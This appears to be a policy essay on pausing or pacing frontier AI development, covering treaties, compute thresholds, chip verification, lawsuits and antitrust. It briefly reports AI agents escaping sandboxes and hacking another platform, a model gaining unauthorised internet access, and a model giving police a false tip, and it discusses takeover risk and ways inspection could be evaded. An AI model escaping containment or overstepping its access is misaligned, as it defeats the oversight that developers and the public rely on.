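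The draft would not restrict training runs below 10²² operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A technical body could also allow runs above 10²⁴ for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine, unless the American or Chinese government vetoed this. The agreement therefore combines a ban that allows exceptions with a licensing regime for medium-sized models.

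In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a court in San Francisco to order a halt without waiting for a treaty. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a Californian law against unfair business practices. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computer systems. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The order would also bar them from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into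 stronger systems.

This order would bind only the five developer groups in the lawsuit, so it would not be an equal delay. Microsoft, Chinese developers and the American government could all continue.

Some American states have asked for orders against OpenAI alone. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want a court to bar it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. OpenAI could continue if it met these conditions, so the orders would work like a licence that only one company needs. OpenAI replied to Florida that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The objection is self-interested but reasonable, since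 a rival with the same faults could otherwise keep developing models.

### The argument for stopping everyone

The case for equal delay has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would have a substantial chance of causing human extinction or permanently taking control from humanity.
2. No developer knows how to remove this danger, however careful it is.
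3. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a system that is too dangerous.
4. Researchers and governments could greatly reduce the danger if they had more time.
5. Governments can stop nearly everyone who is able to build such a system.
6. So governments should stop everyone well short of the danger until it is much smaller.

Most of the evidence on the size of the danger is expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance would justify a halt, because governments require strict precautions in fields such as nuclear power against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

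Advocates of delay differ most from advocates of licensing in claiming that no developer can remove the danger. To support this claim, the complaint in San Francisco alleges that in July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also cites a report that an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. So even Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, has had trouble controlling its models.

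But some of these failures may have ordinary remedies. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) treats much of the problem as basic security. OpenAI, for example, has described cutting off live internet access during training and adding several layers of isolation. Better isolation would make escapes less likely, but it wouldn't give a model the goals its developers intend. The accidents are good evidence that developers don't fully control today's agents, but weaker evidence that nobody could control a superintelligent system.

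MIRI's draft sets its limit low because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Stopping early also makes the ban easier to enforce, since inspectors only need to look for new training until a model exists that is too dangerous to use. After that, they also have to control what people do with it. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment is now out of date, because METR has found that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, so a delay that started today would also have to restrict how developers use the models they already have.

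That is presumably why the plaintiffs in San Francisco want to stop AI from running research as well as stop companies from training stronger models. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, doubts that anyone has defined self-improvement clearly enough to ban it. An engineer might use a coding agent to improve a training program, or the agent might run the experiments itself and choose the best results. The plaintiffs' word "autonomously" seems to cover the second case, but a company could have an employee approve each experiment and argue that a human was in charge.

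The premise about time is harder to support than the others. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they prepare for one that lasts decades. Some companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the safety research. The MIRI team doubts this because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and any system strong enough may already be dangerous. They may be right, but human researchers might also fail, since they would have to make progress during the delay without studying stronger models. Even if they did fail, postponing a catastrophe would benefit the people who lived through the extra years.

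### Finding the chips

Frontier AI training uses thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors could follow most new ones from the factory because few are made and the supply chain is narrow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Almost all of the most advanced ones come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Brookings argued in 2023 that AI training is harder to police than nuclear weapons because data and computing power are easy to get and have endless lawful uses. This is true of ordinary computers, but frontier training depends on these much scarcer chips.

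Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any.

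Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing, since the same machines can run an existing chatbot or train its successor. They could compare the work an operator declares with the building's power use and heat, or rerun part of that work to check the result. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than answering users' questions does, so the limit would prevent large-scale training while still letting the chatbot run.

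Finding hidden clusters would be the hardest part of enforcing a delay on every developer. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find because of its size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Timing a chip's replies could help inspectors verify where it is. An inspector's server would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby, and servers in several places can narrow down its position. If the owner delays the replies, the position only becomes less certain, and inspectors can then assume the chip is somewhere it shouldn't be. But the test fails if the owner extracts the key and puts it in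 a machine somewhere else.

### Chips that need a key

A chip can also enforce a limit itself. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that work only with a renewable digital key. Each key allows a set amount of computation, and a meter on the chip tracks how much the owner has used. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the owner gets another key.

The issuer signs each key with a secret code, and the chip checks the signature, so the owner can't forge a key. Each key identifies its chip, so the owner can't use it on another. It also has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. Intel already sells products with functions that customers must pay to unlock. But a government that tampered with AI chips might gain a decisive military advantage, so these chips would have to resist much more determined attacks.

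A key limits how much a chip computes, but not what it computes. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s perform about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. A company that received enough keys to run that many chips for its customers could instead use the chips to reach the draft's limit for a whole training run in under three hours, so inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing.

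These chips would also take time to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for a mechanism that could resist a capable government trying to avoid detection. Meanwhile, factories keep producing chips without the mechanism. A delay that began soon would have to rely mostly on inspectors visiting data centres, with keys added later. A licensing authority could use the same technology, issuing keys for large training runs only to licence holders.

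### How compute thresholds wear away

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. MIRI's draft uses an older estimate of threefold. The table shows how much computation it would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. The last column shows how many H100s could do this in six months, assuming sixfold annual progress and the same chip speed as before.

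| Years from now | Operations at threefold progress | Operations at sixfold progress | H100s needed for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 6,400 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,070 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 30 |

Intelligence agencies can probably find a secret project that uses 10,000 chips, but a project of this kind would already need fewer. Within three years, it would need so few that agencies would struggle to find it. By then, the 16 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could complete the project in 11 months. After about two years and seven months, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model without breaking the draft's ban, which starts at 10²⁴.

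Thresholds may already be missing important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that covered only models above 10²⁶, like the FRONTIER Act, would not cover them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computation behind these models had typically been too high, so officials who relied on them might think the law covered models that were actually exempt. They would need to see the companies' own records or count the chips.

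If a licensing law keeps its threshold at 10²⁶, more and more developers will be able to build today's most capable models without a licence. The authority may still control larger and more capable models, but it will lose control of dangerous ones that no longer need that much compute to train. A fixed ban would fail more completely, because developers could keep advancing the frontier by training more capable models every year just below the limit.

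Officials could lower the threshold each year, but under a licensing system this would increase the burden on small developers. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for each chip, the run of 4.6 × 10²³ operations in the table would cost about $325,000. In the earlier example of three developers, a licence application cost $10 million, about 30 times as much. If officials instead lowered the threshold for a ban, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

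Their solution is to restrict research as well. The draft would cover work that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train or its chips more efficient, but not specialised work such as drug discovery. Officials would monitor some of the restricted research and prohibit the rest, which nobody could teach or publish. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research, so inspectors could interview many of them and rely on whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The United States has had a similar rule for nuclear weapons since 1946, under which information can be secret from the moment somebody discovers it. Whether that rule is constitutional when applied to private researchers has never been settled, and a ban on publishing AI research would raise the same problem.

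Kaplan's account gives some support to both parts of the draft. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had improved models more than extra computation had in recent years, which suggests that limiting chips alone would not be enough. But Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Stopping large clusters from training new models would therefore probably slow the sixfold improvement too, though nobody knows by how much.

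### Lost benefits

A delay would hold up useful products along with dangerous ones. Brookings pointed to drug development, education and access to legal services, and to benefits nobody can foresee. Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments.

MIRI's draft would preserve some of these benefits by keeping existing models running and permitting specialised medical AI. But a more capable general system might make discoveries that today's models and specialised tools can't. Much of the harm from the delay would fall on people with diseases that such a system could have cured.

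If such a system would prevent one in twenty of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a five-year delay would lead to 15 million preventable deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by just under 0.2 percentage points would save the same number of lives on average. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects five years of research to cut it to 9 percent should therefore support the delay, even without counting future generations. But someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that the extra time won't reduce it, would see no benefit to offset the 15 million deaths.

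### Rivals who continue in secret

One objection to a moratorium is that careful developers might obey it while others secretly overtook them. Scher and colleagues accept this objection when only one country stops. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Those estimates are from 2025, but they explain why the draft aims to include every country.

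Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one started building superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then disrupt the project by other means, perhaps including sabotage or an attack on a data centre, which could start a war. The threat might deter cheating, but only if governments believed that others would carry it out.

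A secret project would be at a disadvantage because it would have to hide its chips and keep its staff quiet for years. Even so, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might one day have to decide whether to abandon the agreement on the suspicion that someone else was cheating. Secret projects are a problem for licensing too, but licensed developers could keep advancing and might stay ahead of a secret rival, whereas under a moratorium the rival could take the lead.

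### Authoritarian states and Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first is a strong objection to stopping only American companies, as the lawsuit in San Francisco would. A treaty that also stopped China would largely answer that objection if inspectors could detect cheating. But the United States would have to give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and accept that a Chinese inspector could refuse an American company's training run.

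Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. If the two countries could verify that both were slowing down, they could probably verify that both had stopped, since checking that nobody exceeds a limit is simpler than checking that everyone advances at an agreed speed. However, a pause would require each government to give up much more, so each would have more reason to cheat. That incentive to cheat seems a better argument that a pause is infeasible than any technical difficulty with inspection.

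A delay also has little political support among governments. Scher and colleagues concede that the will to adopt their agreement does not exist. They propose starting with smaller steps to build trust and make AI projects more transparent, and hope that leaders will change their minds as they learn more about the danger.

In September 2026, an OpenAI model exploited a mistake in the company's network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training and, according to Tuoi Tre News, said it would not resume training its most capable models until additional safeguards were in place. This shows that a leading developer can pause without a treaty, but OpenAI was free to choose when to resume, and its rivals did not have to pause with it.

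People disagree about whether a pause is desirable largely because they disagree about whether developers can make advanced AI safe. Amodei argues that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small" by making the right choices. If he is right, a general halt would sacrifice great benefits to prevent something that good rules could prevent while giving up less. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, in which case nobody can make the right choices yet. Amodei gives an assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to agree with them, but this leaves the decision to the company, which would have to change its mind before it built the dangerous system.

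### The power to enforce a delay

The people who enforce a delay have power even if they never issue a licence, but a simple ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations would leave them little discretion. If two companies each planned a run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to stop both, even if one had a better safety record or better political connections. A licensing authority, which also judges the company, could approve one and refuse the other.

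Exemptions bring this discretion back. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could decide that one company's medical model was safe enough to exempt from the ban and another's was not. The technical body would also decide which training methods developers could use and which research was too dangerous. In an emergency, the head could change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments both approved it. To limit favouritism, the agreement could exempt types of system rather than named companies, and the technical body could publish its reasons for each exemption.

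Enforcers of a delay would have less choice than a licensing authority about whom to favour, but they could interfere much more in companies and private life. A licensing authority can refuse to license a company's next model, whereas under MIRI's draft the United States and China could remotely disable chips if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used. This might also shut down services that hospitals and businesses relied on. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information and control could obstruct legitimate business or restrict personal freedom.

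One safeguard is to divide control of the keys among several parties, but how well this works depends on whose signatures are required. If the United States and China both had to sign every key, either could shut down the other's AI industry by refusing. If either could sign alone, it could give its own developers as many keys as they wanted. The two governments could also add a neutral body as a third signer and require any two of the three signatures. Either government could then get its keys with the neutral body's support, but that body would become a target for pressure and bribery. O'Gara and colleagues leave the design of keys with several issuers as an open problem.

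Scher and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse this monitoring, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligent system that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good reason to accept some intrusive inspection if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, governments would gain new powers over computing and research long before they needed them, and might not give them back.

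Whoever decides when to end the delay also has great power. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it, including a strong record of safety research and a consensus that the methods work. Another possible condition is the creation of a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. If governments allowed only that project to build superintelligence, ending the delay would give it an exclusive right that no company has today.

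## How a delay can favour those already ahead

In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new television stations while its engineers worked out how to keep stations from interfering with one another. The freeze applied to every applicant. Officials expected it to last about six months, but it lasted until April 1952. The 108 stations that already had permission could broadcast throughout, and many of them were the only station in their city as the number of homes with a television grew to roughly 15 million. Most of these stations preferred programmes from the two biggest networks, NBC and CBS. A smaller network, DuMont, could not find enough stations to carry its programmes and closed a few years later.

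The freeze applied equally to all applicants, but it most helped companies that no longer needed to apply. A moratorium on AI could also favour companies already ahead, even if it exempted nobody by name.

### Selling old models while challengers wait

Most proposed moratoriums restrict new training but allow continued use of existing models. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would let people keep using models that exceed its training limit. A company that had trained such a model before the ban could sell it for years, while a challenger could not lawfully train a comparable one.

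The leader would also save money. Suppose a company has revenue of $30 billion a year and spends $12 billion running its models for customers and $15 billion on research and training. Its profit is $3 billion. If a delay cuts research and training spending to $3 billion and prices hold, its profit rises to $15 billion. Prices might fall, because several companies have models of similar quality and anyone with enough chips can run a model whose weights are public. But none of these sellers would face a newcomer with a better model.

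Challengers would do better if the limit were set at the frontier instead of below it. If nobody may train a model more capable than the best existing one, the leader can't advance, but others can catch up. More companies would then end up with dangerous models. For example, a dozen developers might each build a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. A limit on capability would also be harder to enforce than one on computation.

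Governments could instead keep the low limit and make leaders sell access to their models on the same terms to everyone, including competitors. A challenger could then build products on the leader's model, though it would still depend on the leader. Governments could also tax the extra profit, but they would lose that revenue when the delay ended, which would give them a reason to prolong it. The most equal rule would take every model above the limit off the market, but many people would lose tools they use for their work.

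### Stronger models kept inside the company

A developer may have a better model than the ones it sells. If a moratorium covers only release, the developer can keep using that model for its own research while competitors have only older ones. A moratorium that covers only training similarly lets developers keep using the models they have already trained.

Suppose an unreleased model lets the leader do research twice as fast as a challenger. During a 12-month delay, the leader can do as much research as the challenger would do in two years. The public may see no progress in that time. When the delay ends, the leader can put everything it has learned into its next model.

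To prevent this, the rule would have to cover how developers use their own models. It could forbid them to use their newest models for research into better AI, or cap the computation they spend on such research. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, favours a cap in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

Either rule needs inspectors who can see a company's internal work. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, and compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would learn the secrets of several competing companies, and few people have the skills for the job.

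The rule would also take away a company's strongest model, which may be the best one for studying safety. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Withholding them would waste some of the time a delay is supposed to gain.

### Exemptions for safety research and defence

During a delay, legislators could let developers use strong models for safety research only, but safety research often improves products too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to get better ratings, began partly as work on making AI do what people want. It also helped turn clumsy text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. A leading developer with 500 safety researchers could learn a lot during the delay that would help it sell its next model, an advantage that a startup with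 no safety researchers would lack.

One remedy is to make developers publish whatever they learn under the exemption. This would help challengers, but also careless developers and hostile governments. Another is to allow the exempt research only in a public laboratory open to scientists from any company. The laboratory would take time to set up and would be a very attractive target for thieves.

Exempting defence work from a delay would help companies with military contracts. Armed forces that were allowed to keep developing AI would need contractors, and they would mostly choose companies that already have security clearances, data centres and strong models. These companies could keep their teams together at public expense and adapt the results for ordinary customers once the delay ended. The law could forbid them to sell anything derived from the exempt models for a year or two afterwards.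 This might work for weights and code, but engineers could still use what they had learned. Removing the exemption would be fairer to other companies, but some governments would then refuse to join the delay.

### Who ends the delay

An official can favour a company without exempting it from any rule. If one developer's data centre is already running and a rival's new one opens in March, ending the delay in January gives the first developer a head start, while ending it in April lets both start together. The official could also choose a safety test that the favoured company's models already pass.

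The law could prevent much of this by setting the condition for ending the delay in advance and lifting the delay for everyone on the same day, after 90 days' public notice. But legislators would have to write the condition before anybody knows what evidence would show that an advanced model is safe. A badly chosen condition could end the delay too early or prolong it for no reason.

Anthropic recently created this kind of decision for itself. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, which Amodei said he could extend "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). According to Lifland, Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and would continue its other research. Some news reports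 instead described a delay to the model's release.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Share prices are weak evidence about safety, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost Anthropic much. The delay binds only Anthropic, so it gives the company no power over its rivals. A law that delayed all developers until Anthropic was satisfied would give it that power.

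### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence statement. It asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,300, up from the early count in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

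The employees asked for the means to slow down but did not propose a rule, so their request does not yet favour any company. The choice of tools could later favour the leader. If governments learn to count chips but not to check how companies use their internal models, they will be able to stop a challenger's large training run but not the leader's private research.

Some of those involved wanted to go further. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked another company's platform that month, Altman said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

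In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". On a generous reading, he meant that a careful company should not lose customers to a careless one. But a plan that preserves every company's commercial advantage also preserves that of the leader, Anthropic, which, as Karpf noted, had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

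Amodei's proposal in his November essay deals better with this problem. He proposed a law under which developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Unlike a ban on release, this would let the leader sell its best model from the first day but restrict its own use of it. If the leader trained a new model every six months and waited 90 days each time, it could use its newest model to improve future ones only about half the time.

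The wait could help or hurt challengers, depending on what officials compare the new model with. If they compare it with the best model already in use anywhere, a company that is only catching up would not have to wait, and the leader's advantage would shrink. If they compare it with the developer's own previous model, a challenger would have to wait before using a model no better than one its rival already used. Officials could also favour a company by extending only its competitor's wait. A single waiting period for all models of similar capability would reduce this risk, but it would also prevent officials from delaying a particularly dangerous model for longer.

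Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, releases and internal use, through a process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but thinks officials can't avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring risk is so poor. A cap on computation for AI research would leave officials with fewer judgments to make. But it could entrench the leading companies if each company's cap depended on how many chips it already had. To avoid this, the cap would have to be the same for every company, which would restrict the largest companies most.

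### How much time a waiting period buys

Anthropic has begun with a much shorter wait of its own, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities, according to the commitment quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Anthropic calls this an experiment and a small first step.

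Häggström, a mathematician, thinks a 14-day wait before each new generation of a model is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that Claude needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

Two analyses used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much such waits would delay various milestones if applied throughout. The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's medians. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

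| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

Both analyses use the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. His estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

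In September, Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. As Gould and Bostock point out, his 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. A longer wait would provide more time, but the leader would also be more tempted to break the rule, because an idle model would be worth more to it.

### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring them

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different plan on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with adequate safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

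A shared limit at the frontier would let challengers catch up while the leaders waited. What happens next depends on who must demonstrate the safeguards. If each company must do so for its own models, the one with the largest safety team will probably pass first and move ahead alone, much as it would with a licence. If one company's success raises the limit for everyone, each company has less reason to pay for safety work, since its competitors benefit too. A developer with poor safeguards could also advance on the strength of another company's work.

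The companies also need a way to measure capability. A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the *n* pieces that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

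For example, if a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same score it would get by giving each word a probability of 1/4, as if choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain score until they had the required safeguards. Different models divide text into pieces of different sizes, so inspectors would need to convert the scores to a common unit, such as a score per character.

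In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit based on it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Such training can make a model much better at tasks such as programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models.

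A developer could game the measure, for instance, by spreading a model's probabilities more evenly across answers without changing which answer it rated most likely. The model would then have worse perplexity but be just as good at hacking.

These are serious objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki suggested only that the limits could depend partly on it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Tests of hacking or research ability could cover some of what perplexity misses, though companies would probably disagree about those tests too. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning would gain from a limit on text prediction, while one that is better at pretraining would gain from a limit on practical skills. Using several measures makes it harder to favour either, but also harder for inspectors to tell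 whether a company has exceeded the limits.

### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Both OpenAI's plan and Amodei's September proposal involve competitors agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement among competitors to limit supply is a classic cartel. It could help the companies even if AI were perfectly safe. They spend billions on new models to outdo each other, and they would all save money if they improved their models more slowly while customers paid the same subscription.

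Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why an agreement between AI companies to pause could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. If a court treated a coordinated pause as illegal per se, the companies would lose however good their reasons were.

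The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies to pause carries the most risk. Instead, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

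A pause needs firm commitments, a way to check that every company is complying, and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff would use these same features to prove that the companies had an agreement, so making the pause more effective also strengthens the legal case against it.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to use safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that lower prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three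 times the loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

Less than three months after Felstead's article, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In September, Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

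According to the complaint, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The complaint does not allege that the companies are lying about safety, and after the engineers' case it may not need to. The plaintiffs must prove that the companies agreed to slow down, because companies can discuss a shared worry without making a deal.

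### Trump, Sacks and the request for a waiver

President Trump said in September that AI needed no regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, attacks that view but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump published the voluntary accord with the companies later in September, so he was rejecting legal controls more than the idea that companies should take precautions.

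David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March and still chairs the president's council of science advisers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He said that since they were the frontier, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", a line that The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) also quotes. He opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, and told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

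There are good reasons to think a delay can favour the companies already ahead. No law prevents a company from halting the training of a model it believes is too dangerous. An antitrust waiver would be valuable to the leaders whether or not the danger was real, and an approval regime could protect them from newcomers and perhaps from lawsuits. Liability, by contrast, lets any developer build and makes those who cause harm pay for it. The European Union has moved in this direction. From 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product under strict liability, so victims don't have to prove the developer was careless.

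But liability is limited because no company could pay for a pandemic, and a company that slows down alone may achieve little. Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies are safer if both slow down, but if only one does, it loses customers and the danger from the other remains. Each therefore has a reason to continue whatever the other does. Sacks advised the companies to "agree", but doing so could break the law he didn't want to suspend.

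Other officials share his suspicion. The companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called this bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to set limits among themselves (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

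Companies can want both an exemption and a law without contradiction, since the exemption might serve as a stopgap until Congress passes the law. Ferguson's doubt would be more justified if companies lost interest in the law once they had the exemption.

### How the law could allow a slowdown

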